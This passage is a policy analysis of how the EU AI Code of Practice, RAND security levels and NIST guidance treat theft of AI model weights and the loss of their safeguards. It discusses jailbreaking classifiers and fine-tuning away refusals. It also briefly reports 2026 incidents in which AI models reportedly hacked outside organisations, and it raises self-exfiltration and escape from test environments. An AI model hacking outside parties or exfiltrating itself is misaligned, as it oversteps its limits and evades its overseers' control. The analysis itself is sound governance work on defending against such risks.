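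Auditors with access to a developer's internal systems could count the copies of the weights, list every person and program able to read them, and check that the limits on outgoing traffic are switched on everywhere. Outside reviewers have to guess at these facts, so Anthropic could answer its own objection to the December reviews by letting reviewers in. On the day the *Financial Times* story appeared, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have similar access to developers' internal systems to assess their models' capabilities and safety measures. Even a thorough audit, though, would establish only that the defences exist, not that they would prevent a theft.

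Testing how well weights are protected requires someone to try to steal them. In red-teaming, a developer hires a team to attempt the theft, ideally of a decoy file as large as the real weights, while the security staff work as normal without knowing the date. A successful theft proves that the weights are vulnerable, but if the team fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so the team's size and skill matter as much as the result. Using the RAND table as a reasonable guide, a fair test of level 3 would involve ten experienced professionals with several months and a million dollars, which any leading AI company could afford. With AI attackers, which cost only a few hundred dollars a run, a developer could also attack its own network every night and record how often its defenders noticed.

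No one outside a government can realistically test level 5, since the test would need a thousand people working for years. Claims about security at that level will have to rest partly on arguments about how the system is built and partly on help from agencies that know how states operate. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. A separate RAND report covers what government and developers could do to strengthen the industry's security.

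Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this evidence, but not all of it, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. A developer could publish who tested its security, when, with what access, which class of attacker the testers imitated and whether they reached the weights, and share the technical findings only with a regulator. The public knows much less than that about the December reviews. It has only a rating from two unnamed people and a reported complaint about access.

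## What the EU Code asks a risk assessment to say about theft and lost safeguards

A developer with weak security can still present its closed model as safe, unless the rules make it consider that security when assessing the model's safety. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to assess the risks of their most capable models, and the EU Code sets out the steps. Signatories with a dangerous closed model will usually have to consider theft at several of those steps. But they decide how likely theft is, and no clause requires them to assume that it has happened.

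### The duties in the AI Act

Article 55(1) of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely through the EU. Theft is relevant to both their duty to assess risk and their duty to keep the model secure, but the article does not specify how weak security should affect the conclusion of the risk assessment.

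The Act's recitals explain its purpose but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 114, providers should keep assessing risks over the model's whole life. Recital 115 mentions theft, accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures, but only to explain what cybersecurity should cover. Neither recital describes how to assess a model that someone has already stolen.

The EU Code is much more detailed. CSET called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security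 chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Article 55 also binds companies that have not signed the Code, but they must show compliance another way. The research institute GovAI notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those alternatives. Signing does not guarantee compliance, since even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its stated objectives.

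### Theft as a source of risk

Suppose a signatory plans to release a closed model much like Fable 5, relying on classifiers to keep its dangerous biological abilities from customers.

The developer first has to identify the systemic risks the model poses. Four are compulsory for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
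- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Theft is not on this list because it is a way harm can happen rather than a kind of harm. Samwald and colleagues list it in Appendix 1.3.3 among the potential *sources* of systemic risk, meaning factors that might give rise to a risk alone or in combination. These include a model's vulnerability to exfiltration and to having its guardrails removed, poor infrastructure security, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. All of these affect whether someone could steal the example model and what they could then do with it.

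The appendix applies its list of sources to risk identification as a whole, which includes writing scenarios for every risk. It is therefore hard to argue that a developer can skip the sources of a compulsory risk such as biological weapons, even though the instruction to analyse sources appears in the step for finding risks beyond the compulsory four. But the sources are only "potential" ones, so a developer may consider theft and conclude that it matters little for a particular model.

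### Scenarios and estimates

Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for each risk that are "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. For the example model, one scenario might involve a customer who jailbreaks the classifiers, and another a state that steals the weights and trains away the refusals, though the Code doesn't prescribe either.

The developer then works out the pathways by which the harm could happen (Measure 3.3) and estimates its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). It must use state-of-the-art methods for both and take into account what it learned while identifying the risks. It must also gather information from outside the model, for which the Code suggests market analyses of other models and reviews of past incidents. When assessing theft, the market analyses help estimate *H* because they show what anyone can already download, and the incident reviews help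 estimate *p*.

However, the developer only has to estimate the overall risk, without separate figures for *p* and *H*. It may express the result in words, such as "moderate", or as a cell in a matrix, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". The developer must describe the results of its risk modelling to the regulator, so the regulator should be able to see a theft pathway if the developer considered one. But the regulator might be unable to tell whether "unlikely" meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

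### Testing the model and its safeguards

The choice of scenarios also affects how hard the developer must test the model. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They need clever prompts and patience to match a jailbreaker, but they would have to train the model further, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, to match a state that has stolen the weights.

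A developer that leaves out the theft scenario could therefore argue for a weaker test. That argument would be limited, because the same appendix requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the chance of underestimating what the model can do, and gives fine-tuning as an example. Evaluators should also have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. So the Code provides quite firmly for evaluation with safeguards off, whatever the developer decides about theft.

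Appendix 3.3 covers tests of the safeguards. The more the developer's verdict depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test that safeguard, including under attack. The case for the example model depends almost entirely on the classifiers, so a few automated jailbreak attempts would not be enough.

The Code gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning as examples of attacks. If the developer does not offer fine-tuning to customers, testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning mainly shows what a thief or an insider could do. Testing the classifiers does not show what could happen after a theft.

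Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" under attack, but lets the developer take its release and distribution strategy into account. A filter on the developer's servers can therefore count as a good safeguard for a closed model, even though it would be worthless for an open-weight one. This is reasonable for people the developer intends to give access to, but a release strategy does not cover someone who steals the weights.

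### Which version is "the model"?

Several versions of a model can share the same weights, as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's helpful-only test version do. If "the model" meant only the version on general sale, a developer could assess the safest version and ignore the rest.

The Code's glossary does not allow a signatory to assess only the versions of a model that have safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions and their counterparts with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory has to count the risks from these unguarded versions when it judges whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable.

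This definition is the best textual support for taking lost safeguards seriously, but it does not specify who has the version without safeguards. A helpful-only version that a few vetted testers use on an isolated network might add little risk if it stays there, so the assessor still has to judge how likely it is to get out. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors", which is broad enough to cover a thief, though the entry does not mention thieves.

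### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code sets no maximum. For each of the four compulsory risks, developers must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then justify how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

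The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessment, and the effectiveness of its safety *and security* mitigations. The examples given for mitigations are their "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", all of which could happen in a theft.

Suppose the developer puts the chance of theft at 2 per cent but accepts that 6 per cent is plausible. The theft part of the formula, *p* × *H*, could then be three times the developer's best estimate, and the margin should reflect that. The developer decides how wide to make the margin, since the Code requires only that it be appropriate for the risk.

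Measure 5.1 gives another reason to include theft in the margin. Its examples of safety mitigations include limiting API access to vetted users and, at least initially, not offering the weights for download. A developer that cites closed access as a reason its model is safe is therefore relying on a mitigation the Code lists, and theft is the most direct way around it. A margin that allowed for jailbreaks but not theft would cover failures of the filters but assume that access stays closed, which the filters need in order to work.

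Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must first bring them to an acceptable level, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access. For a model already on sale, the options include withdrawing it. Since withdrawal cannot retrieve a stolen copy, the developer needs to consider theft before release.

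### What goes into the Model Report

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would fail.

Theft of the weights seems to be an obvious risk to include in the example model's assessment. The developer could leave it out only by arguing that theft is not reasonably foreseeable or that the risk would remain acceptable even after a theft. The first argument is difficult to make because Anthropic has publicly conceded that a determined state might well succeed in stealing weights. To make the second, the developer would have to pass an assessment that assumes theft.

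If a developer lists this condition and someone then steals the weights, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report, including the justification. The developer would also have to report the theft as a serious incident, generally within five days of learning of it.

The developer may have to revise its estimate even if no theft occurs. It must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute's December results on AI hacking might well be grounds for an update, at least for a developer whose estimate of *p* assumed human hackers.

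Measure 7.3 comes closest to showing the AI Office the consequences of a theft. The report must compare the systemic risks when safety and security mitigations are in place with the risks when the model is "fully elicited", meaning pushed to reveal all it can do. A large gap would show that the developer relies heavily on its mitigations.

The second figure in this comparison differs somewhat from the risk after a theft, though, because the Code does not specify who is supposed to have the fully elicited model. If every customer had it, the risk would probably be greater than if one secretive state did, while a developer that imagined only its own testers using it might report almost no risk. The comparison provides evidence about *H*, but the developer does not have to show that the second figure is acceptable, and can still base its decision to release on the risk with mitigations in place.

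Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken their security. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its practices align with the Code. This general account is no substitute for the assessment of a particular model.

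Anthropic's reasoning about state theft in the Fable 5 System Card amounts to a brief theft scenario and resembles the qualitative estimates that Measure 3.4 permits. It also shows that an estimate without a figure for *p* can commit a developer to little.

### Do these clauses together require a theft scenario?

On a strict reading, they do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Vulnerability to exfiltration is a listed source of risk, so the developer has to consider it.
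2. The scenarios must be appropriate. The glossary defines that word as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose of the assessment, so a developer cannot leave out a major route to harm.
3. The model under assessment includes versions without safeguards, and the safety margin must allow for security failing.
4. Commitment 6, on security, requires the risks from model theft to be acceptable under the same test as other risks. The developer cannot show this without assessing them.
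5. Therefore every serious assessment of a closed model needs a theft scenario.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, because it is hard to see how a developer could find the risk from theft acceptable without having considered any theft. Someone could dispute how much follows from a list of potential sources or a glossary entry.

On the opposing reading, the Code does not require a theft scenario in every assessment, because no clause mentions one and the drafters could easily have added the requirement. The developer chooses the scenarios, the form of the estimate, the criteria for acceptable risk and the width of the safety margin. It may also consider its release strategy when choosing safeguards, and the opening recitals make the whole process proportionate to the risk.

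GovAI also finds that existing requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It adds that evaluations have mostly covered standard external deployment, and less consistently other settings, such as programmes that give trusted customers fuller access. Theft is even further from standard deployment, so developers may well be neglecting it too.

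Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains more broadly that providers still partly define for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This seems overstated for signatories, who must describe how they decided to go ahead with a model. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. The Office could therefore ask a signatory why it left out theft, though it would have to know to ask.

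The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a precedent for choosing between the readings. It interprets a different part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for risk, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the clause. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the idea that a provision should have some practical effect).

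Applied to theft, these methods favour the strict reading for the models that matter most. Taken alone, Measure 2.2 leaves the choice to the developer. But the surrounding clauses repeatedly mention exfiltration, unguarded versions and failing security, and the Code's recitals call for interpreting it in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It would defeat that aim if a developer could justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to its classifiers, without considering that a thief could run the model without them.

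Proportionality counts against requiring a theft scenario in every assessment. If a closed model is no more capable than one anybody can download, or is harmless even without safeguards, theft adds little risk, and a sentence explaining why should be enough. The Code is better read as requiring a theft scenario when the developer's case for acceptable risk depends on safeguards a thief would escape. Developers can largely use their own judgement about how detailed to make the scenario and what probability to assign it.

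### Why the Code stops short of assuming theft

Even on the strict reading, the developer only has to weight the risk from stolen weights by the probability of theft. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability of harm, and a developer has no reason to estimate the chance of theft if it must treat theft as certain.

Commitment 6 supports the same conclusion. It requires developers to protect their models so that the risks from theft become acceptable, which makes sense only if good security can lower the assessed risk. If the assessment assumed theft, a developer would get the same result however well it protected its weights.

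The Code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment. Evidence about *p* is poor, so a supporter of assuming theft might appeal to that principle. But the recital's only specific conclusion is that developers should extrapolate from current trends when identifying risks. That is a good reason to expect attackers to improve, and perhaps to leave a wider margin, but it doesn't justify setting *p* to 1.

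The opposing reading could give the AI Office even less information than a theft-weighted assessment would. A developer might evaluate the model with its safeguards off, report the gap, as Measure 7.3 requires, and justify the release entirely by how well the classifiers work when customers use the model. The AI Office would learn what a thief could do with the model but not how likely the developer thought theft was.

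A developer can hold itself to a higher standard. It writes its own acceptance criteria, so it could decide to release a model only if the risk would be acceptable even if a hostile state had the weights. For a model like the example, that would probably mean removing the dangerous knowledge or not releasing the model. The Code does not require either as long as the developer can justify relying on its security.

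### Guidance and enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance or by challenging an assessment that left out theft. The Code's recitals provide for interpreting it in line with any guidance from the Office on the Act. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make the Code's application consistent, which would be a natural place to agree on what a theft scenario should contain. Some of the Commission's publications concern other matters, such as its report on responsibility within companies and *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report on who should test models from outside. As of September 2026, the European Commission's page for the Code mentioned no revision of the July 2025 text.

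Since 2 August, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests were above all about how developers stop humans or AI from stealing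 their models, but she did not name the companies.

Her description is about preventing theft, so it mainly concerns *p*. It doesn't make clear whether the Office also asked what would happen if prevention failed. The questions on Article 55 may have covered this, since that article includes the duty to assess risk. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores such a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

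In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer in which their models hacked outside organisations. The EU AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She had mentioned the same subjects in August, so these may be the same requests.

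The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and Euronews reported doubts that it does. This matters for theft because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and a thief might prefer to take that one. The Code covers risks during development, but the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. Until then, lighter tests may be enough, so a thief could steal a model before its developer has completed any theft scenario.

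## What the EU Code requires developers to show about security

The EU Code's security duties start before the full risk assessment. Commitment 6 requires a developer to protect a model's weights throughout development, even if it has not yet assessed what their theft could lead to. Each developer chooses which attackers to defend against, subject to a minimum, and must explain to the AI Office how its defences would stop them. The minimum does not mention states, the attackers that leading developers seem least able to stop.

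### The risk from theft must be acceptable

Samwald and colleagues require signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable. An employee who posts the weights online makes an unauthorised release. Unauthorised access can occur without anyone copying the weights. The group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 could use the model but, as far as is known, did not take the weights.

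The developer judges whether these risks are acceptable by the same criteria it applies to misuse by customers. The criteria apply to the risk that remains, *p* × *H* in the formula, so a large security budget or a certificate is not enough by itself. Defences that were adequate for one model may also be inadequate for its successor. If a theft of the new model would do five times the expected harm, the developer has to cut the chance of theft to a fifth to keep the risk the same.

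In the safety framework it gives the AI Office, each developer that has signed the Code must outline the security measures it would need at each tier of capability.

### Choosing which attackers to stop

Measure 6.1 requires developers to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers their security is meant to stop. The goal must cover at least "non-state external threats", insider threats and "other expected threat actors".

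The Code defines a non-state external threat as an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target. RAND's third class of attacker is very close, with the same number of people, the same length of time and a budget of up to $1 million. The main difference is that RAND includes insiders in that class, while the Code treats them separately. RAND also describes its classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a defence that would stop ten people but fail against twelve offers a developer little reassurance.

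The insider category includes industrial spies and sets no limit on insiders' skill or money. The definition does not exclude spies who work for a government, though the drafters may have been thinking mainly of corporate spies. Read literally, it would require a developer that left states out of its security goal to defend against a state's agent on its payroll, but not against the same state's hackers.

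States could also count as "other expected threat actors". The developer has to consider its models' current and expected capabilities, and states have more reason to steal a model that could help a weapons programme or an intelligence service. The leading developers could hardly argue that they expect no state to try, since they are hiring intelligence officers to counter state espionage. The best available counterargument is Anthropic's view that states were not prioritising the theft of Fable 5's capabilities, but that is a judgement about one moment. A smaller signatory whose model is well behind the best could more reasonably leave states out.

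A developer that expects a state to try to steal its weights still has to decide how strong an attack to prepare for. RAND separates a state's standard operations from its top-priority ones, which have a hundred times the budget. The developer could limit its security goal to the standard operations.

AI also makes the minimum harder to apply, because the definition of a non-state threat is based on team size, time and budget, which are poor guides to what an attacker with a strong hacking model can do. Three people with such a model might be "roughly comparable" to ten professionals and so already fall under the definition. Ten professionals with the same model would exceed it, and a developer should probably treat them as another expected threat.

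Under Measure 6.2, the developer must then put in place security that meets its goal, which gives it a reason to set the goal low. According to the December reviews, OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's level 3, so if either company included states among the attackers its goal covers, it would be committing to security it probably can't yet provide. The Code lets developers phase in the required measures as a model becomes more capable. That helps with early training runs, but it's a weak excuse for falling short of the goal with a finished model that already has the dangerous capabilities.

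### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 lists the objectives that security measures must achieve and gives a default way of achieving each one. Some of these defaults are ordinary office security, such as phishing filters, software updates and guest networks kept separate from the work network. The rest deal more directly with the weights.

| Purpose | Default measures |
|---|---|
| Tracking copies | A secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
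| Encryption | At least 256-bit encryption in storage and transit; decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep the data; confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Hardened interfaces | Access only for the people and software that need it, checked at least every six months; security reviews of software that can reach the weights; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insider checks | Background checks on staff and contractors who might get access; training to spot insider threats; sandboxes that confine models |
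| Validation | Independent security reviews, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of staff integrity, and a team that responds to alerts |

The appendix refers to "unreleased" parameters, which almost certainly means unpublished ones, because the duties last until the weights are available for download or the developer has deleted them. On that reading, the duties cover a closed model already on sale.

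A developer may replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective. This flexibility is sensible because companies run their models on different hardware and some defaults, such as confidential computing, are immature.

The appendix is weakest on outside validation. It calls for independent review only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer presumably judges that first. Red-teaming must be frequent "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", but the appendix sets no minimum strength for the team. Yet the testing is meant to give assurance that the defences meet the Security Goal. A two-week exercise by three consultants would be poor evidence that a company could stop ten professionals working for several months. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* welcomes the final text for including red-teaming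 and bug bounties, which the company had recommended during the drafting. HackerOne sells such services, so its approval doesn't show that the requirements are strict enough.

Testing a model's safety can expose the model to theft. The Code requires developers to give outside evaluators access to a version with the fewest safeguards, which is also the version a thief would most want. Developers can reduce the risk by letting evaluators use the model through an API or on the company's premises, without giving them the weights. Evaluators must also have suitable information security, and they may have to pass background checks.

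### What the AI Office gets to see

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe the Security Goal, every security measure in place and how those measures meet the goal. If the developer has departed from a default in Appendix 4, it must explain why its alternative works equally well. The report must also state how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example.

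That reference to RAND requires developers to make a comparison but doesn't require them to reach a particular level. A developer could report that it falls short of level 3 and still comply with Measure 7.3, although it would struggle to show that it could stop the non-state attackers covered by its security goal. The report must also set out that goal, so the AI Office can see whether the developer has left out state attackers.

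Measure 7.4 also requires developers to attach any available reports from independent security reviews carried out under Appendix 4, as far as confidentiality allows. If a developer decides that its own experts are good enough, there may be no such report. The AI Office would then have only the developer's own detailed account of its defences.

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. This exception could matter most for theft by states. Brianna Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments, which would help companies judge which states are likely to attack. But a company that relied on such an assessment might be legally unable to show it to a European regulator, and the AI Office would then have to accept the company's estimate of *p* without seeing all the evidence for it.

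### Reporting a theft within five days

The developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that someone has stolen the weights, barring exceptional circumstances. The report covers when the incident happened, what harm followed, the chain of events and what the developer is doing about it. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of its resolution.

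The definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. An intruder who opened the files without copying them would therefore also trigger the deadline. A failed attempt would probably count only as a near miss, which has no deadline but might require the developer to update its Model Report.

The reporting deadline has no effect if the developer fails to notice a theft. It also does not guarantee that the public will find out, because the report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. A theft could remain little known, as OpenAI's 2023 break-in did for more than a year.

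### When the security duties do not apply

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because *H* is small for such a model. The closed models that UK AISI and CAISI compared with Kimi K3 in July 2026 would not have qualified for the exemption based on those tests, because they were clearly better at hacking than Kimi K3.

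The exemption could still matter a good deal within a year or so of a model's release, because as open-weight models catch up, a closed model may lose its protection under Commitment 6 while customers are still using it. That is reasonable if the closed model's capabilities really are inferior to those of an open-weight model.

The Code's wording does not settle whether "inferior" means less capable overall or less capable in the areas that make theft dangerous. Suppose a developer filters biological threats from a very capable model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their small models, and then releases the weights. On general benchmarks, that model might beat an older closed model that still has the dangerous knowledge. Stealing the older model would then add real risk, even though a comparison of general ability would exempt it. The Code's aim of mitigating systemic risk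 therefore favours comparing the dangerous capabilities.

The glossary also specifies that such comparisons apply to a single version of each model, so a developer might try to exempt the version it sells by counting that version's refusals and filters as a lack of capability. That would defeat the purpose, because a thief can remove the safeguards. The sensible comparison is between the two models with their safeguards off.

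An exempt model isn't exempt from the rest of the Code. The developer still has to assess its risks.

For models that are not exempt, the duties end when the weights become publicly available for download or the developer securely deletes them. Once the weights are public, as RAND puts it, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies". The duties continue after a model is withdrawn from sale, since a retired model left on a server is as useful to a thief as one in service. They also continue if the weights are stolen but not published. Even if one state already has the weights, the developer must keep protecting them from everyone else.

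Commitment 6 does not specify who has to make the weights available, so if a thief published them, the developer's security duties for that model would seem to end. Guarding its own copy would achieve little by then, and the developer would still have to report the incident and reassess the risk.

### If the Security Goal leaves out states

A developer whose closed model has dangerous biological abilities may, as in the earlier example, rely on classifiers to contain them. If it sets and meets a Security Goal that covers criminals and insiders but not states, it still has not shown that the risk from theft is acceptable, because it has given no reason to think that a state would fail to steal the weights.

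The Code's text supports much of this argument. Commitment 6 requires the risks from model theft to be acceptable and does not limit who the thief might be. Measure 4.2 bars the developer from going ahead until those risks are acceptable. The Code also lists malicious actors in general as a potential source of risk, and these can include a state even if the Security Goal does not mention it.

The last step is an inference, because no clause requires developers to include in the risk estimate the attackers that their security goal excludes. A developer could argue that Commitment 6 asks for adequate protection "as specified in the Measures", and that Measures 6.1 and 6.2 specify a goal and the means to meet it. On this view, a developer that meets a properly chosen goal has done what the Code requires, and the risk from theft counts as acceptable.

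That argument is weaker because Commitment 6 contains no presumption to that effect, although the drafters used one elsewhere. Measure 8.1, on who in a company is responsible for risk, is "presumed to be fulfilled" if the developer takes certain listed steps. The developer also writes its own security goal, so if meeting it were enough, a company could lower its assessed risk by setting a goal of defending against fewer attackers. The better reading is that the goal determines which defences the developer must build, and Commitment 4 determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

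Including attackers outside the security goal can greatly raise the estimated chance of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance of theft by criminals or insiders at 1 per cent a year, and the chance that a state makes a serious attempt at 10 per cent. If the developer doesn't claim that its defences would stop a state, it should assume that most such attempts succeed. The overall chance of theft is then closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and nearly all of it comes from attackers outside the goal.

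This is still a theft-weighted assessment, since the developer may argue that states are unlikely to try to steal the weights. But the developer can't count security it hasn't claimed to have, so it has to show either that an attempt is unlikely or that the model would do little added harm in a state's hands. Anthropic's case for Fable 5 relied mainly on the first argument. If the developer can make neither argument convincingly, it has to improve its security, remove the dangerous capability or withhold the model.

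### How the drafts dealt with RAND's levels

The final Code is less definite about the level of security than two of its three drafts. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named no level and left the question open for readers to answer. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adopted RAND's level 3. The drafters explained that people had asked for more concrete requirements, and said they expected feedback on the choice. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made level 3 an explicit minimum.

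| Version | Required level | State attackers |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None named; security in proportion to the risk | Not mentioned |
| Second draft, open for comment until January 2025 | In line with RAND level 3 | Developers "encouraged" to work towards level 4 or above if they expect states to attempt theft |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least RAND level 3 or equivalent | Developers must put in place at least level 4 security, or equivalent, if they reasonably foresee attackers of that class |
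| Final Code, July 2025 | None named; the developer sets a goal that covers certain attackers | Covered if "expected" |

The main criticism the drafters recorded was that the second draft was too prescriptive, because it listed measures every developer had to take. In the third draft, they instead required developers to reach level 3 and turned most of the listed measures into examples. The final Code makes the measures mandatory again, unless the developer can achieve the same objective in another way, but drops level 3. Its definition of a non-state external threat still includes the attackers level 3 covered, so the minimum protection against ordinary criminals may not have fallen much.

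The Code's security requirement has weakened for attacks by states. Under the third draft, a developer that could foresee an attack by a state's standard cyber operations had to put in place security to match (level 4). In the draft's example of how a developer might define its risk tiers, a model needed level 4 security if it could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. The drafters added that such security measures "do not yet exist". A strict level 4 rule might therefore have stopped some releases altogether, which may be why it was dropped.

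The drafters' joint statement on the final text does not explain the change. It mentions only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in general (reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, a website about the Code). Another possible reason is that RAND's benchmarks are preliminary, and regulators may be reluctant to tie a way of complying with EU law to an outside institute's scale. The third draft's minimum still appears in a sample safety framework from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which calls for security that meets at least RAND level 3.

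The final text also narrowed what developers must protect. The second and third drafts covered both weights and unpublished know-how, such as training methods. The specific protections in the final text's Appendix 4 cover only weights, although its general security measures would help protect both. To show the importance of such know-how, RAND cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

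The drafting history can support either side of the argument about states. A developer could argue that the drafters considered requiring defences against states and decided not to. But the third draft's security commitment didn't require the risk from theft to be acceptable. The final Code added that test when it removed the fixed levels, so the test seems to have replaced them. If the test didn't cover thefts by states, the drafters would have replaced a duty to defend against foreseeable state attacks with almost nothing.

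The AI Office could resolve this without amending the Code. In their joint statement, the drafters urged the office to keep issuing guidance on compliance as circumstances change, alongside a review of the Code perhaps every two years. Guidance could specify when developers should expect a state to attack and what evidence they need to claim that none will.

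## What government guidance and law outside the EU require

The US and UK governments mostly ask developers to protect their weights, but not to assess what would happen if that protection failed. The main exception is NIST AI 800-1, the American guideline on misuse described in the first section. It makes the decision to develop a dangerous model depend on whether the developer can keep it secret. But the guideline is voluntary and has been in draft since July 2024. The laws in California and New York are binding but require much less on theft.

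### NIST's condition for models that depend on secrecy

The January 2025 draft begins with misuse in general. NIST recommends that a developer forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, mainly by looking at similar models already in use. The developer should then write "threat profiles", each describing an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, where the model would help, and the harm that could result. For each profile, the developer should estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, counting only what the model adds to the tools the attacker already has.

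Objective 3, "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)", addresses theft. Under Practice 3.1, the developer revisits its threat profiles to determine whether unauthorised access "may pose or significantly increase misuse risk" and, if so, estimates that risk.

Suppose a company plans a model that it expects to be better at finding software flaws than any downloadable model. NIST notes that a criminal group and a state might use this skill differently, so the company should write a profile for each. Stealing the model would let either attacker bypass the company's filters, which would increase the risk substantially, and the company has to estimate by how much. NIST recommends considering each attacker's motives and sophistication, the threat from insiders, and how well the company follows security standards such as SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. "When relevant",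 the company should also consider hiring a team to try to break in. The company thus builds up the *p* × *H* part of the formula one attacker at a time.

"Unauthorized access" is broader than weight theft. It includes obtaining code or other information that would substantially help someone recreate the model, and bypassing security to use the model without copying it. The intrusion into Mythos Preview in April 2026 would probably count.

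Practice 3.2 covers preventing such access. Its fifth recommendation is the strongest statement on theft in any of the American or British documents. Under it, a developer should build a model that "relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk" only when the risk of unauthorised access is "sufficiently mitigated". If the developer learns that this risk has risen, it should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control.

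NIST does not define what it means for a model to rely on confidentiality. The natural reading is that the misuse risk would be unacceptable if an attacker had the model. To find out whether the recommendation applies, a developer therefore has to assess the risk as if the weights had already been stolen, as in a theft-assumed assessment. Even if that risk would be unacceptable, the developer may go ahead with the model if theft is unlikely enough, which is theft-weighted reasoning.

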